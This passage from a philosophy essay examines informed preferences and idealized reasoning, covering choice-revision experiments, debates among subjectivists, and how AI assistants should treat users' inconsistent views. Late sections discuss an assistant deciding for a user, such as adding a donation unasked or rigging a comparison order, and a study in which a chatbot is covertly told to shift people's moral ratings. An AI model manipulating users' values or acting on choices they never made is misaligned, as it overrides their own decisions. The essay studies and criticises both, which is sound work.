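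Counting everybody is the better way to find out whether most people accept transitivity as a standard for their choices, since a person who never wanted the rule and knowingly breaks it is good evidence that not everyone does. But such a person has not contradicted any of their own views about how to choose. Ana accepts all three of her conflicting views, so the smaller group resembles her more closely. For transitivity and consistency, the people in that group who showed a clear pattern split about evenly between correcting their choices and giving up the rule.

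The two teams also describe the same behaviour differently. Suppose someone asks for branch independence, sees that their choices break it, and decides that they prefer the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck would say this person made a mistake in asking for the rule, while Herweg and colleagues would say the person broke it intentionally. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the person has made a repair in both, so the teams disagree only about which side of the conflict to call the mistake.

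To check whether the display had encouraged people to think about regret, Herweg and colleagues gave the same lotteries to another 112 people in a plainer format, which listed each lottery's prizes in order with their probabilities. Most clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional, but nobody broke dominance, whereas 52 percent had done so at least once in the main experiment. The plain format makes it easy for people to see that one lottery is better and hard to see what they might regret. Those who broke dominance in the main experiment may have missed the better lottery, or may have noticed it and cared more about regret.

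If regret was the reason, the person may not be inconsistent. Like the coffee drinker with her cups, they could say that getting nothing after turning down a lottery that paid €30 is a different outcome from simply getting nothing. A revision experiment cannot show whether that difference is worth caring about.

### Showing the conflict without the rule

Researchers can avoid advertising a rule by not stating it. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The same investments came up several times in different forms. For example, one question might offer a 50 percent chance of a further 50 percent chance of some income, and another a single 25 percent chance of the same income. For one investment, 25 percent of students chose it when the chances came in two stages,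 but 43 percent did when they came in one.

The students then saw pairs of their own answers. For each pair, they said whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices or whether the choices should be the same. They could change either answer, both or neither. About half of the pairs were placebos, in which the student's answers already agreed.

Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later to repeat the exercise, 237 came. They changed their answers to agree in 46 percent of the conflicting pairs but changed only 1.9 percent of the placebos, so they were not changing answers merely because someone had asked about them. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. The share for inconsistencies involving two-stage and one-stage chances fell from 26.1 to 8.9 percent.

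Intransitive choices fell even further, from 38.1 percent of the possible cases to 5.3 percent. But students resolved these conflicts by ranking all the options from best to worst, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Students could refuse, and the most common reason they gave was that they didn't know which option they preferred. Only 15 percent of refusals were because the options seemed equally good. Some of these students may have had incomplete preferences, in which case requiring a ranking would have created an order that their preferences didn't have before.

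Reconsidering did not reduce one kind of inconsistency. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had earlier turned down a guaranteed income. The standard theory treats that earlier choice as irrelevant. This inconsistency occurred in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end, so these students may well have thought that the earlier choice mattered.

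Benjamin and colleagues link their procedure to the theories of Railton and Smith. They think that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation and without cognitive error. It helps their case that they could compare the two sessions. If students had only been tidying up their answers, they might have settled on a different tidy pattern each time. In fact, 68 percent of their initial choices were the same in both sessions, and 72 percent of their final choices were. Reconsidering did make the two sessions more alike, but only slightly, and more than a quarter of the final choices still differed. (Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session. Among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose from 73 to 78 percent.)

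The students' explanations also suggest that some of their changes were not corrections of mistakes. After making their answers agree, they said in 46 percent of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38 percent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the principle that the choices should agree. But a student who now wants something different may not have been wrong about what they wanted before. The questions may have helped them form a preference rather than find one they already had.

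A preference that a person forms only while reasoning can still be an informed one if the reasoning was good. Some of the changes in these experiments clearly did not come from good reasoning. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity but 65 percent at their last, probably because they were tired, and an idealization would exclude tiredness.

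### From lotteries to values

Moral beliefs, such as a belief about what one owes to a drowning child, are very different from preferences between lotteries worth a few dollars. In 1971, the psychologist Milton Rokeach described the best-known experiments on conflicting values. Students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and happiness, in order of importance. Rokeach then showed some of them the average ranking of earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He told them that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to compare their own rankings with the average. A control group only ranked the values.

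The students who saw the table later ranked equality higher, and the difference was still there 15 to 17 months afterwards. They were also more likely than the control group to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organization, wrote inviting them to join. These effects lasted much longer than any in the lottery experiments.

It is doubtful that seeing an inconsistency caused the changes in the students' values. A student could rank freedom above equality without contradiction, because they thought everyone's freedom mattered most. Rokeach's comment instead suggested that the students were selfish. They also learned what their peers thought from someone in authority who evidently had a view about it. Rokeach believed that people change their values because they become dissatisfied with themselves, not because of a purely logical conflict. Separating these influences would require giving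 some students the ranking without the comment, and others an equally unflattering comment that didn't point out a conflict.

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports a closer parallel to Ana's case. Many participants strongly agreed with a utilitarian principle about saving as many lives as possible. They then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks following the principle would be wrong. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change lasted at least several hours.

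These participants did the opposite of most people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, who kept the general rule and changed their particular choices. The obvious explanation is that people give up whichever view they hold less firmly. Few people feel strongly about a 20 percent chance of $10, so they readily change their choice to fit a rule that seems sensible. Many are surer that a particular killing would be wrong than they are of any principle about numbers. If that is right, Ana's friend would have to know how firmly Ana holds each of her views to predict which she will change, not just which one is a general principle and which concern particular cases.

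### What a revision reveals about an informed preference

When someone understands a conflict between their views and gives up one of them, there is good reason to think that they would not want their earlier combination of views on reflection. It does not follow that they would want the new one. Savage's satisfaction with his repair does not show that he would have rejected the other repair if he had tried it first. Since the order of questions can influence moral judgments, the same person might sincerely endorse different repairs on different days.

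A refusal to revise is even harder to interpret. Someone who keeps breaking a rule may reject it, may not see that they have broken it, or may just want to finish the experiment. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask people to explain the conflict in their own words, or to predict what the rule would require in a new case. If a person can do both and still breaks the rule, a theorist who insists that the person is irrational can't appeal to that person's second thoughts and needs another argument. The money pump is one such argument, but it has to be sound even if the person rejects it.

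The experiments suggest how to find out more about Ana. Someone could raise her three views in several different orders, present the best case for each repair, and ask her again a few weeks later. They could also ask her to reconsider views that do not conflict, to see whether she changes her mind just because she was asked. If she decided to give the $5,000 every time, and changed her other views only when she had a reason to, that would be strong evidence that giving is her informed preference. If she decided to give when the pond came first and to keep the money when her savings came first, it would be a mistake to treat her last answer as the informed one.

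## Reasons for and against idealizing a person's reasoning

Taking such trouble over Ana's answers is worthwhile only if it matters what she would want after reasoning better. A moral realist can say that it matters because better reasoning would make her more likely to discover what she really ought to do. Subjectivists think that Ana's own attitudes determine what is good for her, so critics ask why subjectivists appeal to the attitudes she would have after reasoning better instead of the ones she has now.

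### Enoch's watch

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, uses an analogy to ask what justifies idealization. Someone who wants to know the time looks at a watch, and can make it more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". If it stopped at ten past three, the time would be ten past three, and nobody would need to charge the battery to make the watch more accurate.

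His argument against subjectivists who idealize goes roughly like this:

1. The natural reason to improve a way of answering a question is that the right answer does not depend on it.
2. According to subjectivists, what is good for a person does depend on her attitudes.
3. So subjectivists cannot give the natural reason for improving those attitudes.
4. They have no other good reason that fits their theory.
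5. So their appeal to improved attitudes is unjustified.

Enoch defends the fourth step by considering the alternatives. Subjectivists might say that improved attitudes give the right verdicts, for instance that the man in Williams's example has no reason to drink petrol. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks philosophers could in principle construct many theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists might also point to ordinary practice, as David Lewis suggested. People unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and then trust their reaction more. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that they are learning about values that exist independently of them.

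He allows one exception, for a philosopher who rejects that assumption but keeps the practice as a tolerable revision of how people think about value. Sobel points out that subjectivists who idealize, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, have typically offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so the exception is a large one. It plausibly extends to ideal reasoning, since people often revise views that conflict, but ordinary practice does not favour any particular way of resolving the conflict.

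Enoch also thinks that the ideas behind subjectivism favour actual attitudes. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that suits her, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Sobel answers that improved attitudes can meet both requirements. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat. It would be odd for them to refuse to ask on the ground that the answer would give them desires that were alien to them. But an actual desire can feel alien to the person who has it, as a smoker's craving often does.

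This answer works better for correcting factual errors than for making desires coherent. Ana would hardly feel alienated from a desire she formed after correcting her arithmetic, but she might well feel alienated from an idealized Ana who no longer cared about a month by the sea because it did not fit her general desire to relieve suffering.

### What accuracy can justify

Sobel's main reply is that subjectivists do have something independent to get right, namely what each option would be like. This is not yet a fact about value, any more than the taste of a flavour was for the ice-cream testers. Subjectivists can therefore have much the same reason to improve a person's information as the owner of the watch has to charge its battery. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to give familiar verdicts would hardly have chosen full information, because it is so hard to know what a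 fully informed person would want. (Enoch maintained his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, an answer to Sobel.)

The reply clearly supports ideal information, including knowledge of what an experience is like. It also supports some ideal reasoning. Schwarz's chess player had a false picture of her move only because she had not put together the facts she knew. If the point is to see options accurately, an idealized person has to draw the conclusions needed to do so.

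However, Ana could see accurately what the charity would do with her $5,000 and what a month by the sea would be like, and still hold her three conflicting views. Sobel's justification covers only non-normative facts about the options, so it doesn't apply here even if we count the charity's relevant similarity to the pond as a feature she has overlooked. That similarity is relevant because of one of her moral views.

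Sobel mentions another justification that a theorist could extend further. The function of reason is to find out what is true, so someone who forms her desires in light of the facts is more rational, and it does not seem arbitrary to give authority to the desires she would have if she were more rational. Sobel sets this justification aside because subjectivists do not seem to have had it in mind. Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately.

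A theorist who idealizes the person as rational could add logical competence and coherence, since both are plausibly part of being rational. Lillehammer objects that this relies on a normative notion of rationality, which is awkward for subjectivists who hope to explain norms in terms of desires. The objection seems minor for logical competence, because a theorist can say that an inference is invalid without saying how anyone ought to live. It is more serious for the claim that a person with unified desires is more rational, since that is already a claim about how people ought to desire things.

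The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both failed to see that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his view, subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

Information and consistency could play different roles. When a theorist gives Ana the facts, her desires come to be about the things she would actually get. Consistency could matter because, if what is good for Ana depends on her point of view and her views about the money conflict, she has no single point of view on the money for a theorist to consult. A subjectivist can offer this as a reason to idealize her reasoning without assuming any independent truth about her good. However, this reason doesn't favor any one of her three repairs, since each would make her views consistent.

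Marko Jurjako answers Enoch with a comparison to colour. Suppose that being red is just looking red to people. A tomato need not then turn brown under a yellow street lamp, because the looks that count may be those in daylight. So even if people's responses make something the case, a theorist can choose which conditions count. The comparison supports setting aside desires that people form when they are misinformed, exhausted or muddled. It gives less support to requiring that desires be coherent, because people largely agree on what light is good for judging colours but not on how unified someone's desires must be before they count.

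### Doing without an ideal person

Other philosophers think that subjectivists need not idealize at all. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) considers two reasons for replacing people's actual desires with the ones they would have if they knew more. The first is that a theory of actual desires cannot handle desires based on false beliefs, but Murphy thinks it can do so in a principled way. The second is that such desires deserve less weight, but Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire's contribution to a person's well-being merely because a false belief caused it.

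Eden Lin defends a similar position in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). One way for a subjectivist theory to avoid idealizing is to judge whether something is good for a person by her attitude when she actually gets it. For example, a woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart but not want the marriage once she is in it, and someone who has never tried pineapple might like it on tasting it. The theory gets both cases right without imagining a better-informed person. But if the woman lowered her expectations and came to want the marriage, the theory would count it as good for her.

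Hubin's theory counts only what people actually want for its own sake. It can treat someone's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch is not satisfied with this either, and asks why only some actual desires should count. Sobel replies that Enoch's default theory would then have to give authority to every desire a person has, including those she disowns.

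Regan Reitsma defends a simpler theory against Jurjako, whose 2024 book makes idealization part of the procedure for working out what reasons a person has. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (2026), he describes a traveller in a great hurry who takes the most direct road, unaware that it is flooded. A longer road would have been quicker. Reitsma says that the longer road was advisable, although the traveller made no mistake in reasoning. In his view, a theorist can explain why it was advisable without asking what an ideal traveller would want. The explanation needs only the traveller's desire, the facts about the roads, and the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take effective means to it.

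Reitsma treats advisability as more basic than good reasoning, because people try to reason well to find out what is advisable. Improving someone's reasoning about means is therefore justified in the same way as repairing the watch. Once the traveller has his end, which road is quicker does not depend on what he thinks, so better reasoning can help him identify the quicker road. The same is true of Ana if she wants to save as many lives as possible and is only choosing between charities.

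It is not true when Ana asks whether a child's life matters more to her than her holiday. A theorist who does not idealize can use only her existing desires. Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists think satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more, so the theorist could compare the strength of her two desires. This comparison does not require Ana's views to be consistent. But if she never thinks about the near child and the distant one together, the strength of her desire to help may depend on which child she has in mind, and the theorist has no obvious reason to prefer one measurement to the other.

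Railton's requirement that the adviser be rational does not help much here. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, takes this rationality to be mainly efficiency in pursuing one's ends. Lonnie, an unwell man in one of Railton's examples, wants to be healthy, so efficiency explains why he would do better to drink clear liquids than milk. But it does not explain why an adviser would want someone called David to enjoy a music festival for its own sake.

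Zhuang considers three possible explanations and finds them all unsatisfactory. If the adviser relies on David's present love of music, the value of the festival depends on David's state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If David would love music only after becoming ideal, it is unclear why that matters to him now. And if nobody else can tell what his adviser would want, Zhuang thinks the theory may be circular. The charge of circularity seems weak, because there can be a fact about what the adviser would want even if nobody can discover it. But the example does show that a requirement of efficiency does not give anyone new ends.

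### Two theorems about stopping to think

A person might also have reason to reflect because, by her own present standards, she expects to choose better afterwards. The model for this defence is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It concerns someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Good proved that if evidence is free, she cannot expect to do worse by looking at it before she chooses:

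E[max EU(option, given the evidence)] ≥ max EU(option)

The left side is what she expects if she looks and then picks the best option, and the right side is what she expects if she picks now.

Suppose Ana is choosing which of two funds to give to. She values a gift to the old fund at 6. A gift to the new fund is worth 10 if its methods work and 0 if they don't, and she thinks these equally likely, so its expected value is 5. If she chooses now, she picks the old fund and expects 6. If she can first read a free and reliable report on the new fund, she will give to it if its methods work and to the old fund otherwise, so she expects (10 + 6)/2 = 8. If the new fund could never be worth more than 5, the report would not change her choice, and reading it would leave her no better or worse off.

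*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) lists several conditions for Good's theorem, including that the person's choice must not affect how likely each possible state of the world is. The theorem can also fail when other people react to her acquiring the information. When the conditions hold, it gives her a reason to want more facts, and that reason does not depend on any independent truth about what is good for her. But Good assumed that she already knows how much she values each outcome.

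London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for people who are still working out what they value. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and at first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. They then realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits them both. London and Mohseni call this value refinement. A person distinguishes versions of an option she had lumped together and decides how much she values each.

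Let *A* be the option she now values most, and U₀(*A*) its present value to her. Reflection divides *A* into two versions, which she will value at *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* be the probability she will then give to choosing the first version if she does *A* at all. She doesn't know in advance what these numbers will be, but she has expectations about them, and the theorem requires two things of those expectations:

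- Refinement reflection principle: U₀(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂]. The value she now gives to *A* equals the value she expects to give it, averaged over its versions, after she has thought about it.
- Refinement uncertainty: she thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ.

If *q* is also strictly between 0 and 1, the expected value of her best option after reflection is higher than the value of her best option now. This is because the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever they differ. So E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] is greater than E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂], which equals U₀(*A*) by the reflection principle.

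Suppose Ana values using her $5,000 to protect children at 6 and keeping it at 5. She has not yet distinguished paying for malaria nets abroad from paying for swimming lessons near the pond. She thinks reflection could turn out in three ways, and that in each she would consider herself equally likely to choose either version, so *q* is always ½.

| Result of reflection | Probability | Nets (*u*₁) | Lessons (*u*₂) | Average of the two | Better of the two |
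|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values the nets more | ¼ | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| She values the lessons more | ¼ | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| She values them equally | ½ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value | | | | 6 | 7.25 |

The expected average is 6, as the reflection principle requires, and the two values differ with probability ½. If Ana reflects first, she can expect 7.25 instead of 6, so an evening's thought is worthwhile if its burden is less than 1.25 on the same scale. London and Mohseni also show that when each further round of reflection is expected to gain less than the last, she should stop once the next gain would be smaller than the burden of another round.

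Refinement can also sometimes remove a dilemma without deciding how much each value matters. Ana might find that a friend would lend her a cottage by the sea, so she could give the money and still have her month there. If that option is at least as good as every other for both the child and her rest, and better for one of them, she does not have to weigh the two against each other, though her three views would still be inconsistent.

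The theorem supports one part of ideal reasoning, drawing distinctions among one's options. It bears much less on consistency, because the person in the main theorem already has a coherent set of probabilities and values. It also doesn't cover changes in a person's ends, such as if Ana stopped caring about strangers or came to think her holiday was worthless. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person more precisely specifies commitments she already endorses, as opposed to experiences that transform her preferences.

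A further gap is that both conditions would hold if Ana did no thinking and instead took a pill that changed her values at random, with exactly the probabilities in the table. The expected value of her best option would again be 7.25, yet it isn't obvious why she would want a pill that might make her love swimming lessons for no reason. Good's theorem would not support taking a similar pill for her beliefs, because, judged by her present probabilities, a random change of belief would not make her any more likely to pick the better fund.

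London and Mohseni intend the person's new values to come from careful consideration, which rules out the pill. But then their argument requires that careful consideration be a better guide than the pill. The theorem does not establish this, though it does give someone who already trusts her own reflection a good reason to reflect.

### Which ideal to consult

A person will find it harder to trust her own reflection if it could lead her to several different conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they may produce different results, and that the person's own attitudes may not determine which one to use.

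He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has one goal, making paperclips, written into a particular part of its program. A theorist could make the robot far better informed and more intelligent while checking that the goal stayed the same. People have no such part, and their desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together. The theorist wants the idealization to turn this tangle into settled values, so those values can't be used to check whether the idealization has gone well.

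One of Carlsmith's examples is an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If an ideal person has read everything, she has read this novel too. Afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. From where she stands now, it looks more like brainwashing. A theorist has to decide whether the idealization includes the novel, and Carlsmith considers three places to look for an answer:

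- Something independent of her attitudes: full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it has everything the world can teach her. But she may still have ends that conflict, and if the facts she knows now cannot tell her which matters more, there is little reason to think that the remaining facts can.
- Her actual attitudes: the theorist could use whatever methods of reflection she now trusts. But she may be torn about methods too, and it is not clear why her views about methods should overrule her other views. If a method would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably blame the method.
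- Her idealized attitudes: the theorist could use the methods she would choose if she were ideal. This is circular, like holding a vote on the best voting system by using the best voting system. It does not help much to require that a method win her approval once she has gone through it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test.

Idealization also has no obvious stopping point. If a theorist says that Ana's values are whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought, someone can always ask why the theorist didn't choose a hundred copies or a million years.

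These problems affect information to some extent, since the order in which a person learns the facts may change what she ends up wanting. But the facts do not depend on the order. If two idealizations gave Ana different beliefs about whether the charity saves lives, at least one would be wrong, and a theorist could identify the error without consulting her attitudes. The same is true of logic. If one idealized Ana thought her three views were compatible and another did not, the first would be mistaken.

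A subjectivist has no such standard for the rest of ideal reasoning, such as how much weight to give simple principles relative to judgments about particular cases. Carlsmith considers borrowing a standard from science, where simple theories often turn out to be true. But that success is a reason to value simplicity only where there is an independent truth for theories to match. A subjectivist has no such truth in ethics, and so needs another reason to prefer simplicity.

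The best reply is that a theory of informed preferences can tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy. Some people are plainly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Carlsmith allows that, similarly, nearly all plausible idealizations of a person may agree on many things. His own idealized selves might differ over a great deal, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks. A theorist can also recognize an improvement without describing a perfect reasoner, just as someone can see that a watch needs a new battery without knowing what a perfect watch is like.

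The reply seems right but incomplete, and it justifies some ideal reasoning as well as ideal information. On any plausible idealization, Ana would stop believing that the charity is useless and give up at least one of her three views. On nearly all of them, she would also notice an obvious consequence of a principle she accepts if she had overlooked it. But the reply doesn't settle the question about the $5,000 if plausible idealizations of her lead to different answers.

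Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better thought of as advisers than as authorities. A person can learn from what these selves would want, but she still has to decide which to listen to, and he thinks such decisions partly create her values. He admits he has no worked-out account of what makes these decisions more than arbitrary. Ana could ask each of her idealized selves why it chose as it did, and might find one answer much more convincing than the other. A subjectivist could then say that she had formed an informed preference about the money, but not that she had held it all along.

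## What an assistant corrects when it points out an inconsistency

Ana cannot really question her idealized selves, but she can talk to an AI assistant. The assistant may know a great deal about charities, can compare things she said weeks apart, and may have her permission to make payments. When it notices that her views conflict, it can do any of three things:

- Tell her that the views conflict.
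- Argue for one repair.
- Act on a repair, by predicting which one she would choose and going ahead as if she had chosen it.

When a user has got a fact wrong, an assistant can usually point out the mistake, show evidence of it, and supply the correct answer. If Ana asks for directions to the charity's office and gives its old address, the assistant can tell her that the office has moved, show her the notice, and direct her to the new address. It can do this because she wants to reach the office and only one address will get her there. Only some inconsistencies can be corrected in the same way.

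### A budget, three flats and $5,000

Maya asks an assistant to turn her trip notes into a table. She has written $420 for flights, $610 for the hotel, $270 for food, and a total of $1,200, but the three prices add up to $1,300. The assistant can point this out, argue that the total is the wrong figure, and put $1,300 in the table, as long as it tells her about the change. Like the diner who added up the dishes wrongly, Maya has no reason to keep her figure once she sees the correct sum.

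That changes if $1,200 is the most she can afford. She could then book a cheaper hotel, spend less on food or raise her limit, and an assistant that wrote $1,300 without telling her would have made that choice for her. Or perhaps the total is right and she mistyped the hotel's price, which is really $510. The assistant can check the booking to find out.

Leo is choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
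|---|---|---|
| Ash Street | $1,500 | 40 minutes |
| Birch Road | $1,600 | 30 minutes |
| Cedar Lane | $1,700 | 20 minutes |

Suppose a man asks an assistant to apply for whichever of three flats he likes best. Birch Road costs $100 more than Ash Street and takes ten minutes off his 40-minute journey. Cedar Lane costs another $100 and takes off another ten minutes. He would rather save $100 than ten minutes, so he prefers Ash Street to Birch Road and Birch Road to Cedar Lane. But he thinks halving his journey is well worth $200, so he also prefers Cedar Lane to Ash Street. He therefore has no favourite, because he prefers another flat to each one. If he has misread one of the rents, correcting that mistake may remove the cycle. Otherwise he has to reverse one of his three preferences, and each reversal would make a different flat his favourite.

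An assistant could easily hide this choice by running a knockout, because Leo would approve every step even though the order of the comparisons determines the winner. If the assistant asks him about Ash Street and Birch Road first, and then compares the winner with Cedar Lane, Cedar Lane wins. If it starts with Birch Road and Cedar Lane, Ash Street wins. If it starts with Cedar Lane and Ash Street, Birch Road wins.

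The assistant can do better by showing him what a shorter commute costs. With 20 working days a month, each extra $100 of rent saves him 400 minutes of travel, which comes to $15 an hour. His first two preferences make sense if an hour is worth less than that to him, and the third if it is worth more. He may now see which preference he wants to drop. If he says the deadline is tonight and tells the assistant to pick, it can apply for any of the three, but it will be following his instruction, not discovering which flat he wanted most.

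Ana asks for a plan for the $5,000 in her account. In earlier conversations she has told the assistant what she thinks about the pond, distance and her savings. It can tell her that these views conflict, since the conflict affects the plan. It could also argue that she should give the money away, but it could argue just as validly that she should revise her view about the pond or about distance instead. If it put a $5,000 donation in the plan because it expected her to agree, it would be choosing for her which view to revise.

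An accurate prediction would not change this. Suppose nine out of ten people with Ana's views give the money after talking to the assistant. Their choice depends partly on what the assistant says, and an assistant that raised the same views in another order might predict the opposite just as accurately. Maya, however, would not insist that her prices add up to $1,200, no matter how the assistant put the matter. Hers is the only one of the three requests in which the assistant can treat the inconsistency itself like a factual mistake.

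### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so Claude should not keep quiet about a mistake merely to please someone. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's "right to reach their own conclusions". OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has had a chapter titled "Seek the truth together" since 2025. It tells models to speak up when a user seems to be making a mistake, and to leave the final decision to the user.

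Both sets of rules clearly allow an assistant to tell Ana about the conflict and discourage it from deciding for her. The right to reach one's own conclusions applies well to Ana's choice among ways to resolve the conflict, but poorly to Maya's total, because a sum has only one correct answer. To apply the two principles together, an assistant has to judge whether an inconsistency leaves the user a choice.

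### Knowing more and thinking faster

A more ambitious idea is that an AI system should act on what people would want if they were better placed to judge. The best-known statement of this idea is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. Yudkowsky was proposing a goal for a future superintelligence that acts for all of humanity, but he built the proposal up from cases of one person helping another. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so a helper who gives him box A has not helped him.

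Yudkowsky aims for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more belongs to ideal information. Someone who chooses box A because they wrongly believe it holds a diamond would choose box B if they knew the diamond was there. Thinking faster belongs to ideal reasoning. In his example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

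The last part of the formula deals with conflicts among a person's own attitudes. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his. Yudkowsky sides with the Fred who has outgrown his hatred, because Fred wishes he were that person. This helps decide how to resolve such a conflict only when the person's wish is clear. It may be unclear for Ana, who might wish both to be more generous and to enjoy a holiday without feeling guilty. Yudkowsky adds that the system should improve people in whatever way they would wish, which leads into the circle Carlsmith described.

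The word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's title refers to agreement between different people's improved wishes. He also describes three quantities for each person. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now, muddle is self-contradiction, and spread is how unpredictable the improved wish is, for instance because several outcomes are likely.

Maya's corrected total involves a very short distance and no spread, since she would agree with it at once. Ana's views are muddled, and her case has clear spread because one idealized Ana gives the money while another keeps it. When muddle and spread are too great, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

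Yudkowsky is stricter still about human helpers, who should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept that. He does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, would not be helping Fred. An assistant that plans spending and fills in forms is much closer to a human helper than to the genie, though the comparison gets weaker as people give assistants more power to act.

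### Proposals that do without a single ideal self

Some proposals from 2026 keep only parts of this target. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that Yudkowsky's test of correctness is still what people would want, so a system cannot apply it without working out the whole extrapolation. They would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They point out that accuracy and competence are already part of knowing more and thinking faster, and that developers can check both today. Their honesty constraint goes beyond Yudkowsky's target because it rules out well-meant lies that his system would tell if idealized people approved of them.

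Above this floor, they want AI systems to adapt to people's differing values. The floor covers Maya's arithmetic and the evidence about Ana's charity, and it rules out exaggerating the charity's results to get Ana to give. But an assistant could still argue very hard for one way of resolving her inconsistency using only true statements, so honesty alone does not protect her choice.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to limit influence directly. They think that interaction helps to form people's preferences and does not just reveal them, so an assistant that aims only to satisfy preferences might do so by changing them. One of their conditions is that an assistant should not be expected to increase the errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. They say that this covers factual error, "not moral disagreement". A separate condition limits conflict among the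 person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values:

Σ γᵗ *D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time *t*, and *s*ₜ is their situation and what they believe about it. *D* measures how much their wants, goals and values conflict at that time. γ can give later conflicts less weight, and ε is the most total conflict the assistant may allow.

Kanwal and Tran leave the measure for *D* open, but the ones they suggest are symmetric, so two parts of a person's outlook disagree by the same amount whichever one is out of line. An assistant could therefore meet the condition by getting Ana to care less about either the sea or strangers. They also require that the person endorse what happened when they look back on it, but a successful persuader would meet that condition too.

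A further condition is meant to prevent this by limiting how far and how fast an assistant may shift someone's preferences compared with some baseline. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limit or the baseline, and Ana's case depends almost entirely on them. If the baseline is an assistant that says nothing, even telling her about the conflict may use up much of the permitted shift. Their last condition is easier to apply. When an assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open, for example by booking Leo a viewing at all three flats.

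Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should help people flourish, not merely avoid harming them, but that users should decide what flourishing means. They contrast guidance the user has consented to with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Ana could consent by asking the assistant to remind her of her principles whenever she plans to spend more than $1,000. But her consent would not determine which of her principles to give up when they conflict.

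### Changing minds in both directions

If conversations with an assistant reliably removed moral mistakes, what people think afterwards would be better evidence of their informed preferences than what they thought before. An experiment from April 2026 makes it hard to assume that conversations do this. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four acts they discussed the act itself, and for the other four a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

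Participants did not know that the chatbot in the moral conversations had instructions to change their ratings. If someone's first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, by raising points such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, by raising points such as foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The average ratings moved the way it pushed:

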